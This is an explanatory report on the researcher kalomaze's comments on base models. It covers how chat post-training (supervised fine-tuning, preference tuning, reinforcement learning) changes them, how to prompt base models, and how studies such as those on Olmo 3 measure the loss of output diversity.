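# Kalomaze on base models and what chat training does to them

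## What kalomaze has said, and the terms needed to judge it

Kalomaze is the handle of a machine-learning researcher who created min-p, a rule for picking a language model's next word, and who posts on X about how people train and use such models. Companies build a chatbot like ChatGPT in two broad steps. They train a network to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train that model further to answer questions and follow instructions. A common complaint about the second step is that it reduces variety, so the chatbot repeats phrases and ideas more than the base model would. People who make this complaint usually blame training on human preferences. The public writing by Kalomaze found for this report touches on this argument in a few places but never sets it out at length, so the report must take most of the case for base models from other people, and it attributes those arguments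 to them.

### How a chat model is made

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A rule called the sampler uses those probabilities to pick a token, then the program adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give more probability to the tokens that come next in text from the web, books and code. Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which labs select from a set 10 to 20 times larger.

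The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert's example is the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of trivia might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

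Many developers now end pretraining with a phase on selected data, called mid-training. Microsoft AI (2026) used it to give its MAI-Thinking-1 model more science, mathematics and code in preparation for reinforcement learning. The company says that pretraining and mid-training give the model broad knowledge and predictive skill but leave its behaviour unspecified. It also kept text written by language models out of pretraining as far as it could. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen team mixed instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models into Qwen2's pretraining. Both kinds of model are called "base models", but chatty output from the second kind reveals little about pure next-token prediction.

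Everything after this point is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, now on the tokens of those answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for later ones, used about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used about a million. A model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, with or without the later stages, is called an instruct model or chat-tuned model.

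Preference tuning comes next. People, or increasingly other models, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model r that scores an answer y to a prompt x, on the assumption that

P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point means that A should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the chat model π to maximise

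average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how much more probable the new model makes its own answers than a reference model π_ref does, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. In the standard recipe, as Lambert explains, the reference is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty therefore keeps the new model close to the fine-tuned one, and if fine-tuning had already removed some of the base model's variety, nothing in the formula would restore it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

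The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The developer checks the model's final answer to a maths problem against the answer key, or runs tests on its code. Answers that match and code that passes are rewarded, so the score doesn't depend on human taste. This stage produced the "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Lambert describes a steady shift of computing power towards this stage.

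How deeply chat training changes a base model is debatable. Lambert holds an "elicitation" view, on which post-training draws out the most useful part of what the base model already contains, so the base model limits how good the result can be. He leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities. If post-training mostly elicits what is already there, a base model contains a good deal that its chat version seldom displays, though users may not be able to get at it easily.

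### Words for sameness

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording or content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses "output diversity collapse" to mean that post-trained models give more uniform answers than the base models they came from. The comparison with the base model is useful because some prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, should get uniform answers.

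Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few answers even though many would be acceptable. Suppose ten first names would suit a character equally well. If the model gives each name a probability of 10 per cent, two samples will match 10 per cent of the time. If training raises one name to 91 per cent and leaves the others at 1 per cent each, two samples will match about 83 per cent of the time. The entropy, a standard measure of spread, falls from 3.3 bits to 0.7.

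Some writers include a cause in the definition of mode collapse. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* introduces it as a side effect of preference-learning methods like RLHF, and links it to the sameness that people call "AI slop" or "ChatGPTese". This definition assumes a cause that needs evidence. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early post that applied the term to language models, blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, but its author later withdrew that claim and apologised for helping to spread misinformation. A follow-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defined the term without a cause, as a large rise in the confidence of a model's output. By that measure, the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had made by supervised fine-tuning, than in its RLHF-trained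 successor.

Slop is a looser term for generic machine-written text with recognisable stock phrases and structures. It overlaps with mode collapse, but a reader can find slop in a single text, whereas mode collapse shows only across many answers to the same prompt. A model could write a hundred different stories that are all full of stock phrases, or repeat one good story free of them a hundred times. A measurement of diversity is therefore at best indirect evidence about slop.

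### Kalomaze's public work

Apart from min-p, most of kalomaze's public output before 2025 was post-training. According to the record on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets, kalomaze worked in 2024 with Anthracite, a group that published fine-tuned models under the name Magnum. In July and August of that year kalomaze updated several datasets, including "Opus_Instruct_25k", which has about 25,000 entries and is named after Anthropic's chat model Claude Opus. Kalomaze has also done preference tuning. Two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Magnum model that appeared in early September have "kto" in their names, and KTO is a form of preference tuning that learns from single answers marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs.

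On 7 April 2025 kalomaze announced on X a move to Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models. The post's text survives on SuperX, an analytics site that reproduces 22 of kalomaze's more popular posts out of about 31,900. Most of the 22 are jokes, screenshots and asides, on subjects such as phone cases or a Transformer built in Minecraft. A careful thread on base models could easily have drawn too few readers to be included. Kalomaze's Hugging Face profile also points readers to write-ups on a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. If an argument doesn't appear in the located posts, that is therefore only weak evidence about what kalomaze believes.

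### The posts

In the post most directly relevant to post-training, from 19 August 2025 (UTC), kalomaze remarked that reasoning models favour musicians whose names contain symbols or numbers, and called this "a hilarious consequence of mathematical post-training". Kalomaze gives the observation and a causal explanation in one sentence, without naming a particular model or recommending anything. The mechanism is only implied. Developers repeatedly reward these models for work with numbers and symbols, and the models then favour numbers and symbols in unrelated contexts.

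The observation seems to be sound. TBPN Digest's *Do LLMs have music taste?* (2025), dated a day earlier, reports the same oddity in reasoning models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek that chose between musical artists in a knockout bracket. It gives a different explanation, which is that a reasoning model that avoids judging between two artists may instead pick the name that comes first alphabetically. The interface then removes the reasoning and returns only the name. Computers normally sort the dollar sign and digits before letters, so $uicideboy$ would beat Taylor Swift even if the model had no preference for symbols.

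Both accounts predict the pattern that kalomaze posted about, but they differ on names made only of letters. Alphabetical tie-breaking implies that ABBA should beat ZZ Top far more often than a fan would expect, while a learned preference for symbols gives no reason to expect this. Google's Gemini reasoning model didn't show the pattern, which favours the Digest's account, because Gemini probably should have shown it if reinforcement learning on mathematics were enough to cause it. However, the reasoning that the Digest gives for the tie-break is a paraphrase of what a model might write, not a logged example. Both explanations could also be partly right, if some developers' training on checkable tasks produced the habit of alphabetical tie-breaking. Running the same bracket on a base model and on the reasoning model made from it would show whether post-training causes the pattern at all.

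The post is weaker evidence for the wider argument about base models than it first appears. "Mathematical post-training" most likely means reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which involves no human preferences. Its claim is that training for one purpose affects unrelated behaviour. It doesn't mention base models or address whether preference tuning makes prose generic.

Earlier, around March 2024, kalomaze opened a discussion thread on the Hugging Face page of Command R, a chat model from the Canadian company Cohere. The title, "Pretrained weights?", reads as a request for the model as it stood before post-training. The thread shows interest in having a base model, but not the reason for it. People want such weights to prompt directly and, at least as often, to apply their own fine-tuning to a model that nobody else has tuned yet. Given kalomaze's work with Anthracite that summer,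 the second motive is at least as likely as the first.

The word "slop" occurs once in the popular posts. On 15 January 2026, kalomaze gave the note-taking program Obsidian as an example of "poweruserslop", a joke about software that is unrelated to machine-written text.

### The judge experiment

The longest technical text is kalomaze's undated blog post *GRPO Judge Experiments*, about training a model to tell which of two passages a language model has tampered with. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

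Kalomaze presented the task as a subjective judgement, unlike the school mathematics in most GRPO demonstrations, but it has a correct answer, because one passage is the original and the other was rewritten by a 14-billion-parameter model that kalomaze had trained to corrupt text subtly. The judge had to write 128 tokens of notes and then answer A or B. Kalomaze trained the judges from base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter judge did about as well as chance.

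The reward had three parts. The main part rewarded correct verdicts, scaled by the fourth power of accuracy across the whole batch, which is about 0.06 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.66 at 90 per cent. Kalomaze used the fourth power because raw accuracy might not give the model enough incentive to improve, but concedes that no rigorous test supports this. The other two parts were a flat bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting and a bonus for notes close to the target length. A wrong verdict received neither bonus. The fourth power may not have had the effect kalomaze intended, because standard GRPO divides the scores by their spread within the group, which largely cancels a factor that all correct answers share. The remaining effect is to change how much correctness counts relative to format and length.

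Most of the failures involved training settings. Cosine and linear learning-rate decay did badly, particularly after a fast warm-up, and kalomaze recommends a low constant rate after a warm-up phase, with gradients clipped at a norm of 0.2. Model size also mattered a great deal. The 3-billion-parameter model improved far more slowly than the 7-billion one and ended up only slightly ahead of a model half its size.

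One of kalomaze's observations does bear on sameness. Kalomaze described the reasoning in the highest-reward samples as "templated". The notes followed a common structure, often acknowledged some ambiguity before the verdict, and used "Additionally," to support a judgement that the model seemed confident about. This stock phrase appeared in the output of reinforcement learning with a checkable reward and no human raters. But the prompt included an example note that opened by claiming one sample was superior to the other, and the reward favoured a fixed length, both of which push towards a template. Kalomaze also selected the top-scoring samples and does not report how often the untrained model used the same structure, so the post cannot show how much of the sameness came from the training.

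Every run described in the post started from a base model, but kalomaze gives no reason for that choice and no result for an instruct model on the same task.

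## How to prompt a base model, and what it does better and worse than a chat model

To prompt a base model, the user writes the start of a document in which the wanted text would come next, then reads several continuations and keeps the best. This takes more work than asking a chatbot and is worth the effort only for some tasks.

### Choosing a model

A model trained on little instruction data is the best choice, because such data makes chatbot-style answers a likely continuation of almost any text. The word "base" in a model's name doesn't guarantee this, as Qwen2 showed. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* explains that developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining. An early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) is therefore a safer choice than a finished model.

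Trinity-Large-TrueBase, from the American company Arcee AI, is a strong early checkpoint that anyone can download in late 2026. It has about 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the company saved it after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before the final phase in which the learning rate falls. The same run continued to 17 trillion tokens and produced Trinity-Large-Base, which scores 83 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Hugging Face's copy of the *Trinity-Large-Base* card lists no instruction data for this model either, but Arcee's announcement rules it out only for TrueBase. The card also names Prime Intellect, which kalomaze joined in 2025, as the partner that supplied the computing power.

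These models need several hundred gigabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent hardware. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* describes a smaller checkpoint with 26 billion parameters, though its training included a lot of mathematics and code. Meta's Llama 3.1 base models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) date from 2024 and appear in much of the research below. The 8-billion version runs on one workstation graphics card, and the 70-billion version runs on four at reduced precision. Alibaba's Qwen3 base models are newer and come in small sizes.

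### From prompt to finished text

Chat software wraps each message in special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, but a base model should get plain text. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, sent their base model only the marker that opens a document, followed by the text. They also found that it often needed a task framed as context, whereas a chat model would accept a command. It is easy to add chat markers by accident, because the sample code on the Hugging Face page for the copy of Trinity-Large-Base sends its test question through a chat template. Chat software usually also has a plain completion mode, which is the right one for a base model.

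The opening of the document has to show where the answer should stop. In Lambert's example about the president in 2006, the prompt didn't do this, so Llama 3.1 405B named Bush and then went on to other politicians. Turning the prompt into a question could make things worse, because questions on the web often come in lists. One model that a researcher had adapted to behave like a base model continued "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, starting with one about the president of Peru.

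A better prompt gives the answer a fixed place in the document:

```
National leaders in 2006
France, Jacques Chirac
Germany, Angela Merkel
United Kingdom, Tony Blair
United States,
```

After three complete lines, the most likely continuation by far is "George W. Bush" and a line break, perhaps followed by a line for Canada. If the user tells the software to stop at the line break, it returns only the name. To get the dates that the chat model Tülu 3 supplied, the user would add years in office to the three example lines. The examples set the format and length of the answer, so any mistake in them is likely to recur in it.

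For longer writing, the prompt is the opening of the piece instead of instructions. A base model might well continue "Write a sad story about a lighthouse" as a list of writing exercises. It is much more likely to write a story if the prompt contains a title, an author's name, the name of a magazine and two good sentences set in the lighthouse.

The user then draws many samples, because a base model's output varies a lot in quality. If one continuation in five is usable, ten samples will include at least one usable one about 89 per cent of the time. The user picks the best, cuts it off where it starts to go wrong, and runs the model again from there. Any bad prose left in would become part of the next prompt, and a base model continues bad prose as readily as good.

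### Signs of failure

The easiest failure to spot is a loop, in which the model repeats a sentence or paragraph and each repetition makes the next more likely. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled base models on competition mathematics and found that 6.7 per cent of the answers ended in repetition and 12.2 per cent never reached a final answer. The remedy is to delete everything from the first repeat onward and sample again.

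Drift is when the text moves to another subject or turns into another kind of document. In an example from Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-base* card, the model continues "Hello! How are you doing?" as a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. A greeting can begin many kinds of document, so the way to prevent drift is to write a longer, more specific opening.

A base model sometimes produces the end-of-document marker after only a paragraph, because short texts are common on the web. An opening that implies length, such as a chapter number or a table of contents, makes an early end less likely.

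The last sign is that the model suddenly starts writing like an assistant, for example by offering further help or adding a summary nobody asked for. Either the prompt looks like a conversation with a chatbot, or the training data contained many such conversations. If rewriting the prompt doesn't fix the problem, the next step is to try another model.

### Why removing the chat habit does not restore a base model

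In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, but not those of its base model. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to recover a base model from it. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes the method. Morris assumed that the weights still held most of what the model had learned in pretraining, so a small change might be enough to make it produce ordinary text again. He changed three layers by training about 60 million parameters, 0.3 per cent of the total, on about 20,000 web documents, which took four days on eight high-end GPUs.

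The new model wrote ordinary web text and reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried. But when the prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes still answered as a polite chatbot, and it could still do reasoning tasks with the original chat template. Critics argued that chat training teaches a model how an assistant writes and also makes it treat every prompt as a chat, and that Morris had removed only the second effect. Morris conceded that the method had not recovered the original weights, and claimed only to have recovered the base model's probabilities "with some error". Morris couldn't measure that error because OpenAI hadn't published the original base model.

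In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues took Llama 2 and OLMo base models and their preference-tuned versions, and trained both kinds further on the same ordinary text. The tuned versions still predicted that text worse than the base models did. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the result counts against the idea that chat training leaves the base model intact underneath.

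### What base models do better

A base model's clearest advantage is in predicting arbitrary text, which is all that pretraining teaches it to do. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. Tuned models did consistently worse than base models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, research papers and BBC news. More surprisingly, they also did worse on collections of instructions and chat-assistant conversations, the kind of text they are trained to produce.

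Li and colleagues attribute this to how the tuned models concentrate probability. On its own output, a tuned model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. About a quarter of a tuned model's answers to the same prompt shared at least one sentence-length string word for word. They suggest that these fixed phrases work as an outline that keeps a long answer coherent, so the change that makes tuned models worse at prediction may also be useful.

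West and Potts studied tasks where predictability is a handicap. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each, one from Meta and three from the Tülu project with different amounts of post-training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. On a standard statistical measure, their answers were at least roughly ten times further from uniform than the base model's. The base model also favoured 7, but much less, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. West and Potts also raised the temperature of the tuned 8-billion-parameter models until their next-token entropy at least matched the base model's, but their numbers were still less uniform.

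When generating sequences of ten numbers, some of the larger tuned models used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the base model did, but mainly because they avoided repeats. A random sequence of this length most often contains three repeats, as the base model's sequences did.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that used the probabilities of each model's next move to choose the best reply. The scores below for the 70-billion-parameter models are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

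| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, full post-training | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's chat version | −50 | −38 |

Writing poems is closer than picking random numbers to what people want from base models. For each of four topics, paid raters compared fifteen four-line poems in pairs, five from the base model and five from each of two tuned models. The base model wrote the poem ranked most original on all four topics. If the three models were equally good, it would do that by chance about once in 81 tries. But it never wrote the poem ranked most pleasant, and it came first in overall preference on only one topic. Its typical poem ranked between tenth and eleventh in overall preference. First place depends on a model's best poem, so these wins are most relevant to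 a user who draws many samples and keeps one. They don't show that the base model's average poem was better, and four topics of short poems are too few to conclude much about stories or essays.

Users also report that base models are better at imitating a particular writer's style. In one forum discussion, a blogger said that a friend had spent a long time trying to get various models to write like the blogger, and that switching to the Llama 3.1 405B base model had helped most. This second-hand anecdote isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the evidence on text prediction, because imitating a style means predicting what that writer would write next.

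### What they do worse

Base models are worse than chat models at following instructions. A chat model will usually follow "four lines, no rhymes, mention the sea", while a base model needs a document in which those features are likely, and may still leave them out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models often gave unformatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt contained no examples. Base models are also less likely to solve a problem on a single attempt. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics with checkable answers raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 71 to 84 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and from 10 to 19 per cent on the harder AIME competition. Base models also have no training to refuse dangerous requests.

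The other drawback is that the user has to choose among the outputs. A program can check a thousand answers to a maths problem in seconds, but a person has to read twenty openings of a short story to pick the best one. Part of a base model's apparent creativity therefore comes from the user's taste.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A low score on one attempt can hide a model that succeeds now and then. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

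pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 5 per cent of the time, while a tuned model solves half of the problems 50 per cent of the time and never solves the rest.

| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 19% | 47% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the tuned model at the fourteenth sample. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately before the results are averaged. Applying it to the tuned model's average of 25 per cent would give almost 100 per cent at k = 64, which would hide the problems that model can never solve.

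Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing when they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics. The trained versions led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes solutions easier to reach without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the whole curve above the base model's. The coding tests point the same way, but they started from instruct models, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

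One objection is that a model given enough attempts will sometimes guess the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote such reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the answers to the hardest questions by hand. Of 25 very hard school-level questions that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one sound solution. They could check only six of the harder AIME problems, and five had at least one. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on the school-level questions, but six problems are too few to rule it out on AIME.

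*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do, which then combine into solutions the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so even with 256 attempts it has only a 22 per cent chance of solving it at least once. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, a single attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time. The base model could in principle have produced the same solution, so whether the ability is new depends on what "new" means, but for most users it is.

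However, a model may also need to be taught how to combine steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could already do the separate parts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a model learns nothing from the hardest problems. GRPO, the method kalomaze used for the judge, reinforces answers that score above their group's average, and when every answer is wrong, none do. In the worked case above, all eight answers in a group from the base model would be wrong 66 per cent of the time.

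Their remedy is to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tune the model on a stronger model's solutions to about twenty of them, and then run reinforcement learning. They repeat this process for a total of three rounds. Across five models, it raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is the best evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model solves. But fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions is a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add ability, and at least three of the five starting models were already post-trained.

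Other work supports the view that base models already have most of the ability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled from a base model, favouring whole answers that the model already gave high probability. Without training the model, they reported single-attempt results comparable to those from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a fixed limit on answer length and found a smaller effect, with a gain of 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 and no consistent gain on AIME.

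Zhang and colleagues let the 4-billion-parameter base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90 per cent of the trained model's gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", which a user could do in the prompt, recovered 35 per cent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut accuracy by more than half. The training was evidently useful for teaching the model where to check its work.

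At k = 256, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61 per cent, while the mixture of the two solved 67.5 per cent, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the mixture reveals new abilities, but the result suggests that it can keep the trained model's better choices without losing as much variety as the trained model's own output does.

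Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems mostly to make existing solutions easier to reach, though it can extend them when the model has first seen examples of the missing skill. The base model's advantage at large k is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Unit tests make that easy for code, but someone choosing among 64 sampled poems has to read them all.

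## How to test whether post-training narrowed a model's output

The test is to give a base model and its post-trained versions the same prompts, at the same sampler settings, and measure how much each model's answers to a prompt differ from one another. It works best on a model family with a released checkpoint after every stage, because comparing only the first and last models can't show which stage caused any narrowing. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one such family.

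### Measuring variety

Researchers at the University of Sheffield describe a repeatable test in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* For most tasks, they took 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each from every model. They set the temperature to 0.6 and top-p to 0.95, so the sampler considered only the most likely tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. If a model reasoned before answering, they deleted the reasoning and compared only the final answers. Every model needs the same settings because a lower temperature makes any model repeat itself more. However, the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, so the test probably understates how varied that model's output is in normal use. Anyone repeating the test should run it at both temperatures.

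Wording and meaning need separate measures. For wording, the researchers counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens across the 16 answers and corrected for length. For meaning, they used a second network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The semantic diversity of a set of answers is then

D = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

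The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different answers in the set. The table shows both measures for 16 answers in a simplified case where any two answers are either identical or unrelated.

| The 16 answers | D | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| 15 the same, one unrelated | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Two groups of eight | 0.53 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

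The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only words would make the stories look more varied after post-training. Loops may partly explain the base model's low wording score, since a model that repeats a paragraph produces few distinct sequences.

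The last step is to check quality, because errors also count as variety. Suppose a base model solves a sum in 8 of 16 attempts and gives 8 different wrong answers in the others, while the tuned model is right all 16 times. Diversity has fallen, but the tuned model has lost nothing of value. For tasks with checkable answers, the remedy is to calculate D for all the answers and again for only the correct ones. Stories have no answer key, so a person or another model has to discard the incoherent ones first.

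### Why training on rewards can narrow output

The objective for reward training given earlier was the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. It has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability before this stage of training. For any two answers A and B, it follows that

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

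Suppose A and B are the only two candidates, they start out equally likely, and A's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.2, the exponential is e¹, or about 2.7, so A gets 73 per cent of the probability. With β = 0.05, it is e⁴, or about 55, so A gets 98 per cent. The difference in reward is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty almost eliminates B.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model's scores are surely not accurate enough to justify that certainty, and if human raters tend to prefer familiar text,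 the gap will usually favour the more conventional answer.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but that probability can be so small that no user would ever see the answer. In the example above, B would keep a probability of about one in 10⁸⁷ at β = 0.001.

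Training on checkable tasks usually gives every correct answer the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers doesn't change. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β. The ideal solution therefore removes wrong answers but leaves any existing narrowness among correct answers unchanged.

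In practice, training can do worse than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula can't explain any run that settled on 2, because with equal rewards the initially less likely answer should never overtake the other, so something in the training process must have added to the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. One plausible mechanism is that the model is rewarded only for answers it samples, so an answer that gets ahead by luck is reinforced more often and pulls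 further ahead.

When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, the more likely answer after training depends on the penalty strength, β. Suppose B starts out ten times as likely as A, but A's reward is higher by 0.2. The two end up equally likely when β = 0.2/ln 10, or about 0.087. B remains more likely than A only if β is above that value, so varying β mostly changes which answer dominates.

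Another common explanation for the narrowing is the form of the penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new model's own answers. Textbooks call it "mode seeking" because it tends to fit one peak of a distribution and ignore the rest, and the Sheffield researchers repeat this explanation for DPO. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this happens when a model is too simple to represent several peaks, which isn't true of a language model. They show that forward and reverse KL can each give varied or narrow results, depending on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities.

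How far a real model moves towards the ideal solution depends on how long it is trained. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3 model on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions. After GRPO, semantic diversity had fallen from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of functionally distinct answers had gone from 4.01 to 3.96, which is well within the margin of error. Both drops are much smaller than the formula predicts for a fully trained model with a small β.

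### The first dispute over the cause

People were arguing about causes before anyone had properly compared the training stages. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already argued that the standard reinforcement-learning objective makes a language model's distribution collapse. In 2022 a researcher at Conjecture who posts as Janus described what looked like an example. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while an older GPT-3 base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no one answer.

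Janus first blamed RLHF, then withdrew the claim when credible sources reported that OpenAI probably hadn't used it on this model. OpenAI's documentation describes the method as supervised fine-tuning, but human preferences could still be a cause. The training examples included model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, so the raters' taste shaped the model even though that stage used no reward model.

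Others at Conjecture then tried similar prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model's choices were not consistently more spread out than those of the tuned models. They suggested that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, might keep a model close to its starting point. But they measured only the spread of probability over the next token, which can miss similarities between whole answers. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, a model over-trained to write positive text ended every story with a wedding party. The stories reached the wedding in different ways, so the model's next-token probabilities could still have been spread out.

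Another reply to Janus was that narrow output is often what users want. If a model assigns a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth. This is a good defence for factual questions but a weak one for story ideas, where a user who asks again usually wants something different. A standard reward model can't reward that variety, because it scores each answer separately.

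### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The Sheffield researchers tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics, code and questions about contested values. The checkpoints belong to three lineages that start from the same base model. The Think models reason before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same stages, but their fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. The developers trained the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

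The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

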